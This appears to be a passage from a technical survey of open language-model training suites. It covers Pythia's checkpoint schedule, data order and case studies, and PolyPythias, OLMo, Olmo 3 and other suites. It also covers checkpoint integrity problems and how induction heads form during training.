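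Both sets trained for about 300 billion tokens, to match GPT-3 and OPT. The standard models therefore trained on only about nine-tenths of the Pile, while the deduplicated models went through their data almost one and a half times, starting the second pass at around step 98,700. Checkpoints from before that step are better for comparing the two sets to study the effect of duplicates, because afterwards the deduplicated models also trained on repeated text.

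Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication on standard benchmarks. On LAMBADA, though, the deduplicated model scored higher than the standard one at all eight sizes, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Most of these gaps are individually within the margin of error, but their consistency suggests a small real advantage on that test.

### One recipe for eight sizes

Every Pythia model uses rotary embeddings and runs attention and the MLP in parallel, as GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B do. The table lists what varies between the models. The last two columns are calculated from the published parameter counts, and the storage column assumes two bytes per parameter.

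| Model | Layers | Width | Heads × size | Learning rate | A100 hours | Tokens per parameter | All 154 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 × 64 | 0.00100 | 510 | 4,258 | 22 GB |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 × 64 | 0.00060 | 1,030 | 1,848 | 50 GB |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 × 64 | 0.00030 | 2,540 | 740 | 125 GB |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 × 256 | 0.00030 | 4,830 | 296 | 312 GB |
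| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 × 128 | 0.00020 | 7,120 | 212 | 436 GB |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 × 80 | 0.00016 | 14,240 | 108 | 855 GB |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 × 128 | 0.00012 | 33,500 | 44 | 2.1 TB |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 × 128 | 0.00012 | 72,300 | 25 | 3.6 TB |

The most important constant is the data order. At step 40,000 the 70M and 12B models have trained on exactly the same text, so if only the larger one can recall some fact, a difference in exposure cannot be the reason. Order also matters when comparing models of the same size. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that data order can change how biased a model becomes. If a researcher edits the data and also reshuffles it, a change in the model could come from either, whereas with a fixed order the edit is the only difference.

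The drawback is that all eight sizes share any accidents in this data order. If a cluster of unusual documents arrived at step 30,000, every model might change there together, and the change could easily be mistaken for a general law of training. The deduplicated set is a partial check, since its text comes in a different order.

Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, four to eight times the usual batch for models under a billion parameters. Because every model uses the same batch size, a given step number means the same amount of text and the same number of weight updates at every size. The large batch also saved time, since the 70M model could spread over 32 processors, whereas the batch sizes used for GPT-3 would have allowed only 4. Biderman and colleagues saw no convergence problems, although the common view was that small models train badly on large batches and that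 parallel attention and MLP hurts models below 6 billion parameters. They found that Pythia performs about as well as OPT, which is fair overall but not at every size. On LAMBADA, the 160M model scored 32.8% against 37.9% for the OPT model of the same shape, and the 410M model scored 51.6% against OPT's 45.2%.

Pythia also keeps the embedding and the unembedding as two separate matrices. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both jobs, which forces the vector that represents a word on the way in to be the direction that raises its logit on the way out. Earlier work on the tuned lens had suggested that separating them makes interpretability easier. The cost falls almost entirely on the small models. Each matrix has 50,304 rows, one per vocabulary entry, so in the 70M model the pair takes up

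$$2 \times 50{,}304 \times 512 \approx 51.5 \text{ million}$$

parameters, or 73% of the total. Only 18.9 million are left for the layers. In the 12B model the pair accounts for just 4%. By total parameters the suite spans a factor of 168, and by parameters in the layers it spans about 600. Biderman and colleagues recommend the second measure for most analyses.

### The checkpoint schedule

Training ran for 143,000 steps. EleutherAI saved the random starting weights (step 0), then ten checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. That gives 1 + 10 + 143 = 154. The number of tokens a model has read by step $s$ is

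$$s \times 1{,}024 \times 2{,}048 = 2{,}097{,}152\,s$$

Training has covered 1.07 billion tokens at step 512, 136 billion at step 65,000 and 299.9 billion at the end. The doubling schedule samples the first billion tokens closely, but later checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. A mechanism that forms within a few hundred steps in the middle of training is therefore absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, with no record of it forming.

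To see the data a model was trained on between two checkpoints, a researcher downloads the pre-tokenised data, merges the pieces into one file and runs a script that prints the batches for any range of training steps. In its instructions, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI warns that preparing the data for a full training run takes over a day. It recommends the pre-tokenised files over tokenising the Pile again, because only those files guarantee the original order.

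The full history of the 6.9B model takes about 2.1 TB, more space than most personal machines have. It has 154 checkpoints, and the weights of each fill two files of 9.91 and 3.94 GB, according to the listing at EleutherAI's *pythia-6.9b*. One complete set of eight sizes takes about 7.6 TB, and both sets take about 15 TB. Most projects need less, since each checkpoint is a separate download and the whole history of the 70M model fits on a memory stick.

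Those figures cover only the weights. EleutherAI trained Pythia with Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter and uses them to size each update. Resuming training exactly requires those averages too. At four bytes each, they would take up four times the space of the weights, or close to 15 TB for the 12B model's full history. EleutherAI offers them for download only for the final step and asks people who need others to get in touch. Outsiders can therefore examine any checkpoint, but they can't continue a run from the middle exactly as the original did. Restarting Adam's averages from zero disturbs the first updates even when the data is unchanged, so a careful experimenter would restart an unedited control run in the same way.

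Users have also reported flaws in the published files. Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* includes reports of missing 12B checkpoints at steps 4,000 and 32,000, and of identical weights at steps 0 and 1 for every model. If the second report is right, each model has 153 distinct checkpoints.

### Retraining on changed pronouns

EleutherAI had the optimizer states and used them in the first of three case studies. Biderman and colleagues resumed training the deduplicated models of 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, which is about 10,000 steps or 7% of training. They changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the remaining text. They also resumed the 1.4B model from 63 billion tokens before the end, or 21% of training. The original runs are the controls because they used the same text with the original pronouns.

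The Pythia paper measures gender bias with two benchmarks, WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs. It adapts WinoBias into a multiple-choice test. In one question, a mover asks a librarian where to find the books, and the model chooses whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and a score of 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs presents two versions of a sentence and counts how often the model gives the more stereotyped one a higher probability.

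Bias fell on both benchmarks at every size. On WinoBias, the 6.9B model's bias changed from stereotypical to anti-stereotypical. Accuracy on LAMBADA dropped only slightly, so the retraining did little harm to general performance.

The experiment shows that pronouns in the last 7% of the data can shift what a model does, but it is weaker evidence that the models became less biased. The edit pushed only toward feminine pronouns, and a model that had simply learned to prefer "her" everywhere would get about half the WinoBias questions right if male and female stereotypes were equally common in them, so it would look unbiased. The 6.9B model's score below 0.5 needs some other explanation. The effect of size is also confusing, because larger models started out less stereotyped on WinoBias but more biased on CrowS-Pairs. Biderman and colleagues suggest that greater capacity lets models learn more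 complex relationships between jobs and pronouns in the first case and makes them learn bias more strongly in the second. Since greater capacity is used to explain both results, it doesn't predict much. Biderman and colleagues also leave open whether CrowS-Pairs is a reliable measure.

### Whether late text sticks better

The second study tested whether a model is more likely to memorise text it reads late in training. Several of the researchers expected this, because the model has less time to work late text into its general representations. If so, developers could make sensitive documents less likely to be memorised by placing them early in training.

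Biderman and colleagues counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They tested the opening 64 tokens of every training sequence, in training order. They say the choice of 32 was largely arbitrary, and that testing all reasonable lengths would have taken about as much computation as training the models again.

If position makes no difference, memorised sequences should turn up at a constant average rate and independently of one another. This is a Poisson process. In any batch of 512 sequences, the probability of finding $n$ memorised ones is then

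$$P(n) = \frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}$$

where $\lambda$ is the average number per batch. The researchers counted the memorised sequences in each batch for the 12B models and plotted the quantiles of those counts against the quantiles of the best-fitting Poisson distribution. The points lay close to a straight line, both with and without deduplication. They concluded that moving a document earlier or later does little to protect it. Their practical advice is to put sensitive documents at the start anyway, because the developer can then check a half-trained model and notice the problem before the run is over.

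The plot is good evidence against a large effect of position but poor evidence against a small one, because it pools all the batches without showing where each came from. Suppose the rate rose steadily from four memorised sequences per batch at the start to six at the end, a 50% increase. The variance of the pooled counts would be about 5.3, compared with 5 for a constant rate, and hardly anyone would spot that difference on the plot. Graphing the rate against the training step would be a more direct test.

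### Term frequency and arithmetic

Researchers using models such as GPT-J had already found that a model does arithmetic better with numbers that are common in its training data. They had only fully trained models, so they could not tell when in training this effect appears. Biderman and colleagues asked the deduplicated models "What is $x_1$ times $x_2$?" for every $x_1$ from 0 to 99 and every $x_2$ from 1 to 50, along with a matching set of additions. For each checkpoint, they counted how often $x_1$ had appeared in the training data up to that point. They ran a similar test on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, by counting the training sequences that mention all the important names in a question and its answer.

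They report a "phase change" after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training. From then on, the accuracy of models with 2.8B or more parameters depends on how common the relevant terms are. They did not see this dependence in earlier checkpoints, and it is largely absent from smaller models. The change looks more gradual in their multiplication results. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the 10% most frequent and 10% least frequent values of $x_1$ when the prompt contains four worked examples.

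| Step | Tokens read | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 27 billion | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 82 billion | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 136 billion | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 191 billion | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 245 billion | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Small and large models clearly differ, but it is unclear when in training the turning point comes. By step 39,000 the gap is around 30 points in both large models, and in the 12B model it grows at every later measurement. Part of the late growth may come from repetition, because the deduplicated models begin their second pass through the training data between steps 91,000 and 117,000. The gap also depends on the number of worked examples in the prompt. With none, the 2.8B model's gap never exceeds 11 points and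 ends at 4, while the 12B model's reaches 42.

The effect might seem to emerge with size for a simpler reason. Models below a billion parameters rarely got the arithmetic right, even with 16 examples, and a model that gets almost every multiplication wrong can't do much better on common numbers than on rare ones. The dependence on frequency may just become visible once a model is accurate enough for its scores on common and rare numbers to differ.

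The correlation does not prove that frequency is the cause either, because common numbers such as 2 and 10 are also easy to multiply by. Researchers could use Pythia to test causation by resuming training with some numbers made rarer, as the pronoun experiment did with "he", but Biderman and colleagues did not run this test for arithmetic.

### Renamed and retrained models

Two changes in early 2023 can confuse readers of older Pythia research. On 20 January, EleutherAI renamed the models. The parameter counts in the old names excluded most or all of the embedding parameters, so the model now called 70M was previously called 19M. The old names of the other models were 125M, 350M, 800M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B and 13B. EleutherAI also found that a typo had made one model smaller than intended, and replaced that model.

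On 31 March, EleutherAI replaced the whole suite. In the first release, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models were trained on batches of 4 million tokens and the rest on batches of 2 million. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its starting value in models up to 2.8B but to zero in the two largest. The retrained suite uses one batch size and one learning-rate schedule, adds early checkpoints up to step 512, and was trained with faster attention code. The old models are still available with "v0" in their names.

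In v0, the three models with the larger batch trained for 71,500 steps, and EleutherAI relabelled their checkpoints to line up with those of the other models. According to EleutherAI's *pythia 6.9b v0*, the 1.4B checkpoint labelled step 1,000 is actually from step 500. At that point the model had read as many tokens as the other models had at step 1,000, but with half as many weight updates.

The old and new schedules differed between small and large models, the sort of inconsistency that Pythia was meant to remove. Biderman and colleagues reran all their analyses on the new models and report that the results held, which is mildly reassuring. Training both sets twice took 544,280 processor-hours, double what the final models needed.

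### What still differs between sizes

The retrained suite is not perfectly matched either. The 1B model was trained in a different 16-bit number format because its loss spiked late in training and did not recover when it used the same format as the others.

The models' shapes are a bigger problem. Depth does not rise steadily with size, since the 410M model has 24 layers and the 1B model has 16. The 1B model also has half as many attention heads as the 410M, each four times as large. Five of the eight models have the same shapes as GPT-Neo or OPT models, which allows direct comparison with those families but prevents the suite from scaling by a single rule. If a researcher finds a circuit in the 410M model and not in the 1B, the cause could be size, depth or the size of the heads. Comparing the 1B with the 1.4B at least holds width constant, at 2,048.

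The learning rate also varies, falling by a factor of about eight from the smallest model to the largest, which is normal because larger models generally need smaller steps. A mechanism that forms earlier in a small model may therefore do so partly because each update moves its weights further.

Every model in the suite trained on the same number of tokens, so the smaller models got far more tokens per parameter. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter produces the best model for a fixed computing budget. The 12B model got 25, and the 70M model got more than 4,000. Longer training usually still helps a small model, but it did not always help here. Between step 93,000 and the end, the standard 70M model fell from 21.4% to 18.5% on LAMBADA and the 160M from 36.8% to 32.8%, while every larger standard model improved. Among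 the deduplicated models, the same two sizes fell even further, and the 410M slipped by half a point, which is within the margin of error. The standard models stopped just short of finishing one pass through the data, so a second pass can't explain their drop. Comparing final checkpoints across the suite therefore means comparing two small models that are past their best on this test with large ones that are still improving.

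EleutherAI trained each model once on each copy of the Pile, with the random seed set to 1234, the default in its software. A steady trend across eight sizes is unlikely to be due to chance, but a single model that stands out could be. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a small test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the standard 410M model scored 56.7%, while the next four sizes up scored between 36.5% and 38.5%. This could reflect the model's shape, its random starting weights or noise in the test, and a single run isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

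Biderman and colleagues decided against training several copies because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million, or $400,000 each. EleutherAI has since trained nine more seeds of the smaller models in the PolyPythias project. According to instructions that Ecosyste.ms copied in March 2025, the largest model with these extra seeds has 410M parameters, well below the 2.8B at which the frequency effect appears.

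## Later open suites and what each one releases

Some later projects have repeated small training runs many times to separate the effect of a model's size from that of its random seed. Others have trained larger models on far more text and also published checkpoints from the fine-tuning that follows pretraining.

### PolyPythias and the effect of the seed

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the five smallest Pythia models (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters). EleutherAI added the 14M and 31M models to the original eight. Each size got nine new runs on the standard Pile, for ten seeds including the original. Every new run has checkpoints at the same 154 steps as the original, about 7,000 new checkpoints in all.

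The seed sets the initial weights and determines how the Pile is cut into training sequences. The training software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so two seeds produce different sequences as well as a different order. The team published what is needed to rebuild the shuffled data for each seed, so a researcher can look up what a run had trained on by a given step. Of six extra 160M runs, three change only the data and three change only the initial weights. The published stability results come from runs that vary both together, so it is still open which matters more.

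At each size, average accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests varies little with the seed. Larger models did better on four of the eight tests, while models of all five sizes scored near chance on the rest. One of the tests with near-chance scores is the Winograd Schema Challenge, on which the original 410M model had scored unusually high, so that score was probably luck.

Individual answers depend on the seed much more. The team measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa,

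$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, perhaps because untrained models all favour the same wrong answers, and settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000. On a test with four options and 25% chance agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs pick the same option on about 62% of the questions. Two models with nearly the same score therefore get partly different questions right. A researcher who explains why one Pythia model answers a particular question should check the explanation on other seeds. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did this for the 14M model. They studied attention heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, and repeated their analysis of how those heads develop on every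 seed.

Scores on the gender-bias benchmarks varied widely between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias. These benchmarks include CrowS-Pairs, one of the two used in Pythia's pronoun experiment. This is another reason to interpret that experiment cautiously, although runs resumed from a shared checkpoint should differ less than runs with different seeds.

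The team also looked for runs that went wrong by comparing each run's final accuracy on four tests with the average for its size. They flagged only two runs as more than two standard deviations away, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. The training loss of both runs had also spiked, so the crude threshold seems to have identified a real fault.

They then looked for earlier signs of the fault in the weights by fitting a hidden Markov model, which sorts the checkpoints into a few states using summary statistics such as the average size and spread of the weights. Normal runs passed through five states in order. The two bad runs skipped a state, later fell back to an earlier one, and began to deviate long before their accuracy dropped.

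This is of limited use as a warning, because the team could predict final accuracy reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, when stopping the run would save little. Their regression on the number of checkpoints in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy at 410M but only 3% at 160M. With ten runs and five counts that always add up to the same total, such a regression would explain about 44% by chance. The good fit at 410M mostly reflects two unusually bad runs.

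Two of the ten runs at 410M failed in this way, and none of the forty smaller ones did. Ten runs are too few to show that instability grows with size, but they give no reason to assume that the larger Pythia models, which have one seed each, are stable. The 1B model's loss had already spiked in EleutherAI's first attempt to train it. The models with several seeds stop at 410M because larger ones would have taken too much compute, which limits what the seeds can be used for. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) left out every Pythia model below 410M because those models performed too poorly on its tasks. But Rivière and Trott found that the 410M model did 92% as well as the 12B model on ambiguous words, so it is large enough for some questions.

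### What the newer suites contain

The most complete newer releases come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that trains the OLMo models. LLM360 publishes training checkpoints and data along with finished models. Its first two models, both 7B, were Amber, trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on more code. SmolLM3 is a 3B multilingual model from Hugging Face.

| Suite | Sizes | Pretraining checkpoints | Earliest checkpoint | Training data and its order | Runs per size | Post-training checkpoints |
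|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 154 per run, on Pythia's schedule | Step 0, then step 1 | Public, with the order known for every seed | 10 | None |
| LLM360 Amber and Crystal | 7B each | Amber has 360, numbered 0 to 359 instead of by step; Crystal's are grouped by training phase | Amber's number 0 | Public | 1 | Finished chat models |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Irregular up to step 1,000, then as often as every 1,000 steps (7B) | Step 0 (1B), step 150 (7B) | Public, with the order set by published configurations | 1, with several second-stage branches | After each fine-tuning stage |
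| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | All intermediate checkpoints from three stages | Nothing between steps 0 and 1,000 | Public, as the exact mixes used | 1 | After each stage, and during reinforcement learning |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | About 118, one every 40,000 steps (94 billion tokens) | Step 40,000 | Drawn mainly from public datasets | 1 | Instruction-tuned model |

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) also count Marin (8B and 32B), Apertus (8B and 70B), Gaperon (8B and 24B) and LLM360's newer K2-V2 (70B) as fully open. The two 70B models are about six times the size of the largest Pythia model. OPEN-1B, the 2026 release whose training steps outsiders can replay bit for bit, comes in only one size.

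None of these suites replaces Pythia for comparing sizes. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 7B model trained on 4.05 trillion tokens, the 13B on 5.6 trillion and the 32B on 6.6 trillion. The two Olmo 3 models differ in more ways. The 32B trained with twice the 7B's batch size (8 million tokens rather than 4 million) and twice its peak learning rate. Ai2 stretched the 7B's learning-rate schedule to cover one full pass through the data, or 5.93 trillion tokens, and cut the 32B's schedule off at 5.5 trillion. If a circuit appears in the 32B model and not in the 7B, size is only one of several possible causes.

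Both Olmo 3 models also use sliding-window attention in three of every four layers, so heads in those layers can attend only to the previous 4,096 tokens. Researchers tracing how information moves through a long document have to account for this limit. The issue doesn't arise with Pythia because its whole context is 2,048 tokens.

### Training in stages

Ai2 trains its models in stages, each with its own data, whereas each Pythia model was trained on one dataset. For OLMo 2, 90 to 95% of pretraining computation is on a broad mix of text. The rest is "mid-training" on the best web documents, other selected sources and synthetic mathematics, while the learning rate falls to zero. Olmo 3 is pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtrained on 100 billion. A third stage, of 50 billion tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B model, trains the models to handle longer texts.

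The result is a base model, which Ai2 then turns into an assistant in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers in which one is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has it attempt problems such as mathematics questions and rewards answers that a program confirms are correct. Ai2 publishes a model after each step, so researchers can investigate which step produced a behaviour. Ai2 also releases a set of 7B models called RL-Zero, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

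In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) used these releases to trace where reasoning models get the habit of writing "wait" before they reconsider a step. In Olmo 3 7B, the word appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining, 4.03 times after midtraining, and 4.94 times after the long-text stage. Reinforcement learning in the RL-Zero mathematics model then raised the rate to 12.68. The habit probably came from the midtraining data, which deliberately included examples of step-by-step thinking, and was then amplified by reinforcement learning, which many people credit as its source. A researcher with only the base and finished models could see the increase from reinforcement learning but not where the base model got the habit.

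The evidence shows at which stage the habit appeared but cannot link it to particular documents. It also comes from single training runs, so the error bars cover only the randomness of sampling text from each model. A wider set of 18 runs supports the conclusion, though. In each run, other developers or the researchers themselves applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that lacked the word. The word stayed almost absent in 17 of them, while scores on a 500-question mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18.

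RL-Zero also addresses a problem with much open research on reinforcement learning, which starts from models whose pretraining data is secret. A rise in a benchmark score might therefore come from questions the model had already trained on. Ettinger and colleagues removed any reinforcement-learning problems that overlapped with the pretraining and midtraining data.

Researchers can also rerun the later stages of training. Ai2 published the final first-stage checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B with the optimizer's running averages. For Pythia, EleutherAI offers these averages for download only for the final step. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) resumed from the OLMo checkpoint with Ai2's published settings and data order, then put the altered model and a control through the same SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. With this setup, a researcher can change some text late in pretraining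 and follow the effect into the finished assistant, whereas Pythia's pronoun experiment stopped at the base model.

### Why step numbers are hard to compare

The number of tokens per training step varies from model to model. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that the first stage of OLMo 2 1B took 1,907,359 steps to process four trillion tokens, or 2.1 million tokens per step, the same as Pythia. OLMo 2 7B used about 4.2 million per step. At step 1,000, Pythia has processed 2.1 billion tokens, Olmo 3 7B about 4 billion and Olmo 3 32B about 8 billion.

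Counting tokens solves only part of the problem, because the runs also differ in length. Step 1,000 is 0.7% of the way through Pythia's training but less than 0.1% of the way through Olmo 3 7B's pretraining. Token counts suit questions about early learning. All the PolyPythias models begin to give better-than-random answers at around 2 billion tokens, whatever their size or seed. Other changes follow the learning-rate schedule. In the same models, the directions that encode grammatical information shift fastest around step 2,000, when the learning rate peaks, and slow down as it falls. In a run with a longer schedule, these directions would probably need more tokens to settle.

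Training in stages adds further complications. The step count restarts in each stage of Olmo 3, so "step 1,000" can refer to three different checkpoints unless the stage is also named. When OLMo 2's mid-training begins, the data changes and the learning rate starts its final decline, so either could be the cause of a mechanism that appears just afterwards.

Some final models are made by merging the weights of several training runs. Ai2 ran the last stage of OLMo 2 7B three times, each for 50 billion tokens in a different random order, and averaged the resulting weights. For Olmo 3 32B, it ran midtraining twice and merged the two results. A merged model does not lie on any of the runs that produced it, so its weights jump from those of every earlier checkpoint. It also has no single last piece of training text, because the merged runs ended on different text.

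### How one study chose its suite

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, explain which suites they considered and why they rejected most of them. They wanted to follow the unembedding matrix through training, to learn whether a model can hold an answer internally before the unembedding can express it. They needed weights that were easy to load and a fixed tokenizer, so that each row of the matrix stood for the same token throughout. They also needed enough checkpoints around step 1,000, where they expected the matrix to change quickly.

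Pythia met all three requirements, and its separate unembedding matrix let the researchers study that matrix on its own. They used the 160M, 1B and 6.9B models. They added OLMo 2 7B to check whether the results were specific to Pythia's design, but did not treat it as another point on Pythia's size scale because its architecture, tokenizer, data and optimizer are all different. They took 32 checkpoints from each model, and 20 of Pythia's were from before step 10,000.

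Most of the rejected suites lack early checkpoints:

- Olmo 3 has no first-stage checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000.
- Previews of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's Llama, start after step 1,000.
- TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, has its first intermediate checkpoint at step 5,000, after 10 billion tokens.
- SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps.
- Cerebras-GPT, a family from the chip company Cerebras, does not document its early schedule, and some versions need special code to load.
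- LLM360's Crystal needs special code too, and Amber's checkpoints are numbered in sequence instead of by training step.

The reason for rejecting Amber is the weakest, since a researcher can usually convert a position in a sequence into a token count. Liu and colleagues used Amber and Crystal, alongside OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Pythia, to study whether models acquire skills in the same order, which does not require a close view of the first thousand steps. They compared the models by token count, up to the first trillion tokens, with about 20 checkpoints each. That is one checkpoint every 50 billion tokens over the full range (they report roughly 20 billion), which is far too coarse for the unembedding study. The steps missing from Olmo 3 also limit other work on early training. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*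 that Pythia begins to learn word endings before 100 million tokens, but they had no Olmo 3 checkpoints from that period to compare.

Researchers can also choose a suite for the quality of its models. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) chose OLMo 2 7B as the best model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints. It used ten of those checkpoints, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and used Pythia only as a check.

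Even Pythia's checkpoints were barely frequent enough for He and colleagues, who found that the unembedding reorganises between about steps 512 and 1,600. Only the step 1,000 checkpoint falls strictly inside that window, so they can date the change to roughly the first 1% of training but can say little about the order of events within it.

The researchers couldn't test the cause with any published suite either, because none varies how fast the unembedding learns while keeping everything else the same. They trained four 31M models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's published data, in Pythia's order. Three runs differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding. Each run took about 21 hours on one graphics card, so a small lab can run this kind of experiment when a suite's design leaves a question open. However, each model was trained only once, and all four are far smaller than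 the models the explanation is meant to cover.

### Duplicate checkpoints and how to catch them

Published checkpoints are sometimes wrong. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found that 10 of the 40 BLOOM checkpoints they downloaded formed five pairs with byte-identical weights, though each pair was supposed to come from two different training steps. They could not tell which step was correct, so they dropped all 10, which left only four of the eight checkpoints for the 1.7B model.

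| BLOOM model | Steps with identical weights |
|---|---|
| 560M | 10,000 and 500,000 |
| 1.7B | 1,000 and 10,000 |
| 1.7B | 250,000 and 300,000 |
| 3B | 200,000 and 250,000 |
| 7.1B | 100,000 and 200,000 |

The files load and run normally, so a researcher who did not look for duplicates would get plausible but false results. If the 560M pair comes from step 500,000, a graph of almost any ability would show the model nearly fully trained at step 10,000. If the pair comes from step 10,000, the ability would seem to collapse late in training and then recover. The other pairs would produce plateaus that are easy to mistake for a pause in learning.

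The reported match between Pythia's checkpoints at steps 0 and 1 may be a similar fault. Pythia's training records should also be used with care. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that the released telemetry for two model sizes was pieced together from more than one run.

The simplest check is to compare file digests. A digest is a short string computed from every byte of a file, so two files with the same digest are almost certainly identical. This check would have caught all five BLOOM pairs. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) used it on seven Pythia sizes and confirmed that no file it read shared a digest with a file from another step of the same model.

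A digest check misses a checkpoint that is unique but carries the wrong step number, as well as identical weights saved in two file formats. A researcher can catch many of these cases by running every checkpoint on the same few pages of text and plotting the loss, which should fall steeply at first and then slowly. The plot would probably show whether BLOOM's 560M pair belongs at step 10,000 or step 500,000, but it would be much less reliable for nearby steps such as 250,000 and 300,000, between which the loss hardly changes.

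Developers also replace files after release, as EleutherAI did with the whole Pythia suite in 2023. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the snapshot hash of every model downloaded for the study, including the full chains of fine-tuned OLMo models. Each hash identifies one exact version of a repository, so anyone repeating the work can request the same files even if the default download has changed.

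## What checkpoints and matched sizes have shown about how mechanisms form

Researchers mostly use checkpoints to find out when a mechanism forms and whether it stays the same afterwards. The best-known such mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the logit of "sat" because "sat" followed "cat" earlier.

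### Induction heads

An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the next position. The residual stream at "sat" therefore records that the previous token was "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head attends to "sat", because that position records "cat" as the previous token, and copies "sat" forward as the prediction. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occur together in the training data.

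*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. In the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy, and raises that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot predict them from memorised text.

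"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 of Anthropic's models through training, none of them public at the time. It measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this advantage was below 0.15 nats early on, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then hardly changed. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at finishing "Dursley" after its first appearance, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

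Two experiments suggest that the heads cause the improvement. One changed the architecture so that a single head could do the whole job. Each head mixed the key vector of a token with that of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning they had lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The other experiment removed heads from small models one at a time. In models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

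The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on them, saved only about 15 checkpoints of each, and trained every model once. They also note that a model may first learn to combine its layers during this window, which would produce other mechanisms at the same time as induction heads.

Public checkpoints have confirmed roughly when induction heads form. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that the heads appear in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens. But Pythia's checkpoints reveal little about how they form, because only one checkpoint, at step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens), falls inside the window that Olsson and colleagues reported. Pythia's learning rate also finishes its initial rise at step 1,430 (3 billion tokens), so it is unclear from Pythia alone whether the learning-rate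 schedule determines the timing. Olsson and colleagues checked this in their own models, and the window did not match any scheduled change.

To watch a mechanism form, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to copy the right label from examples in the prompt (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*). The loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. At the end of training, cutting the first layer's heads off from the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the same cut hurt performance more, so the model used a cruder method before the induction circuit formed.

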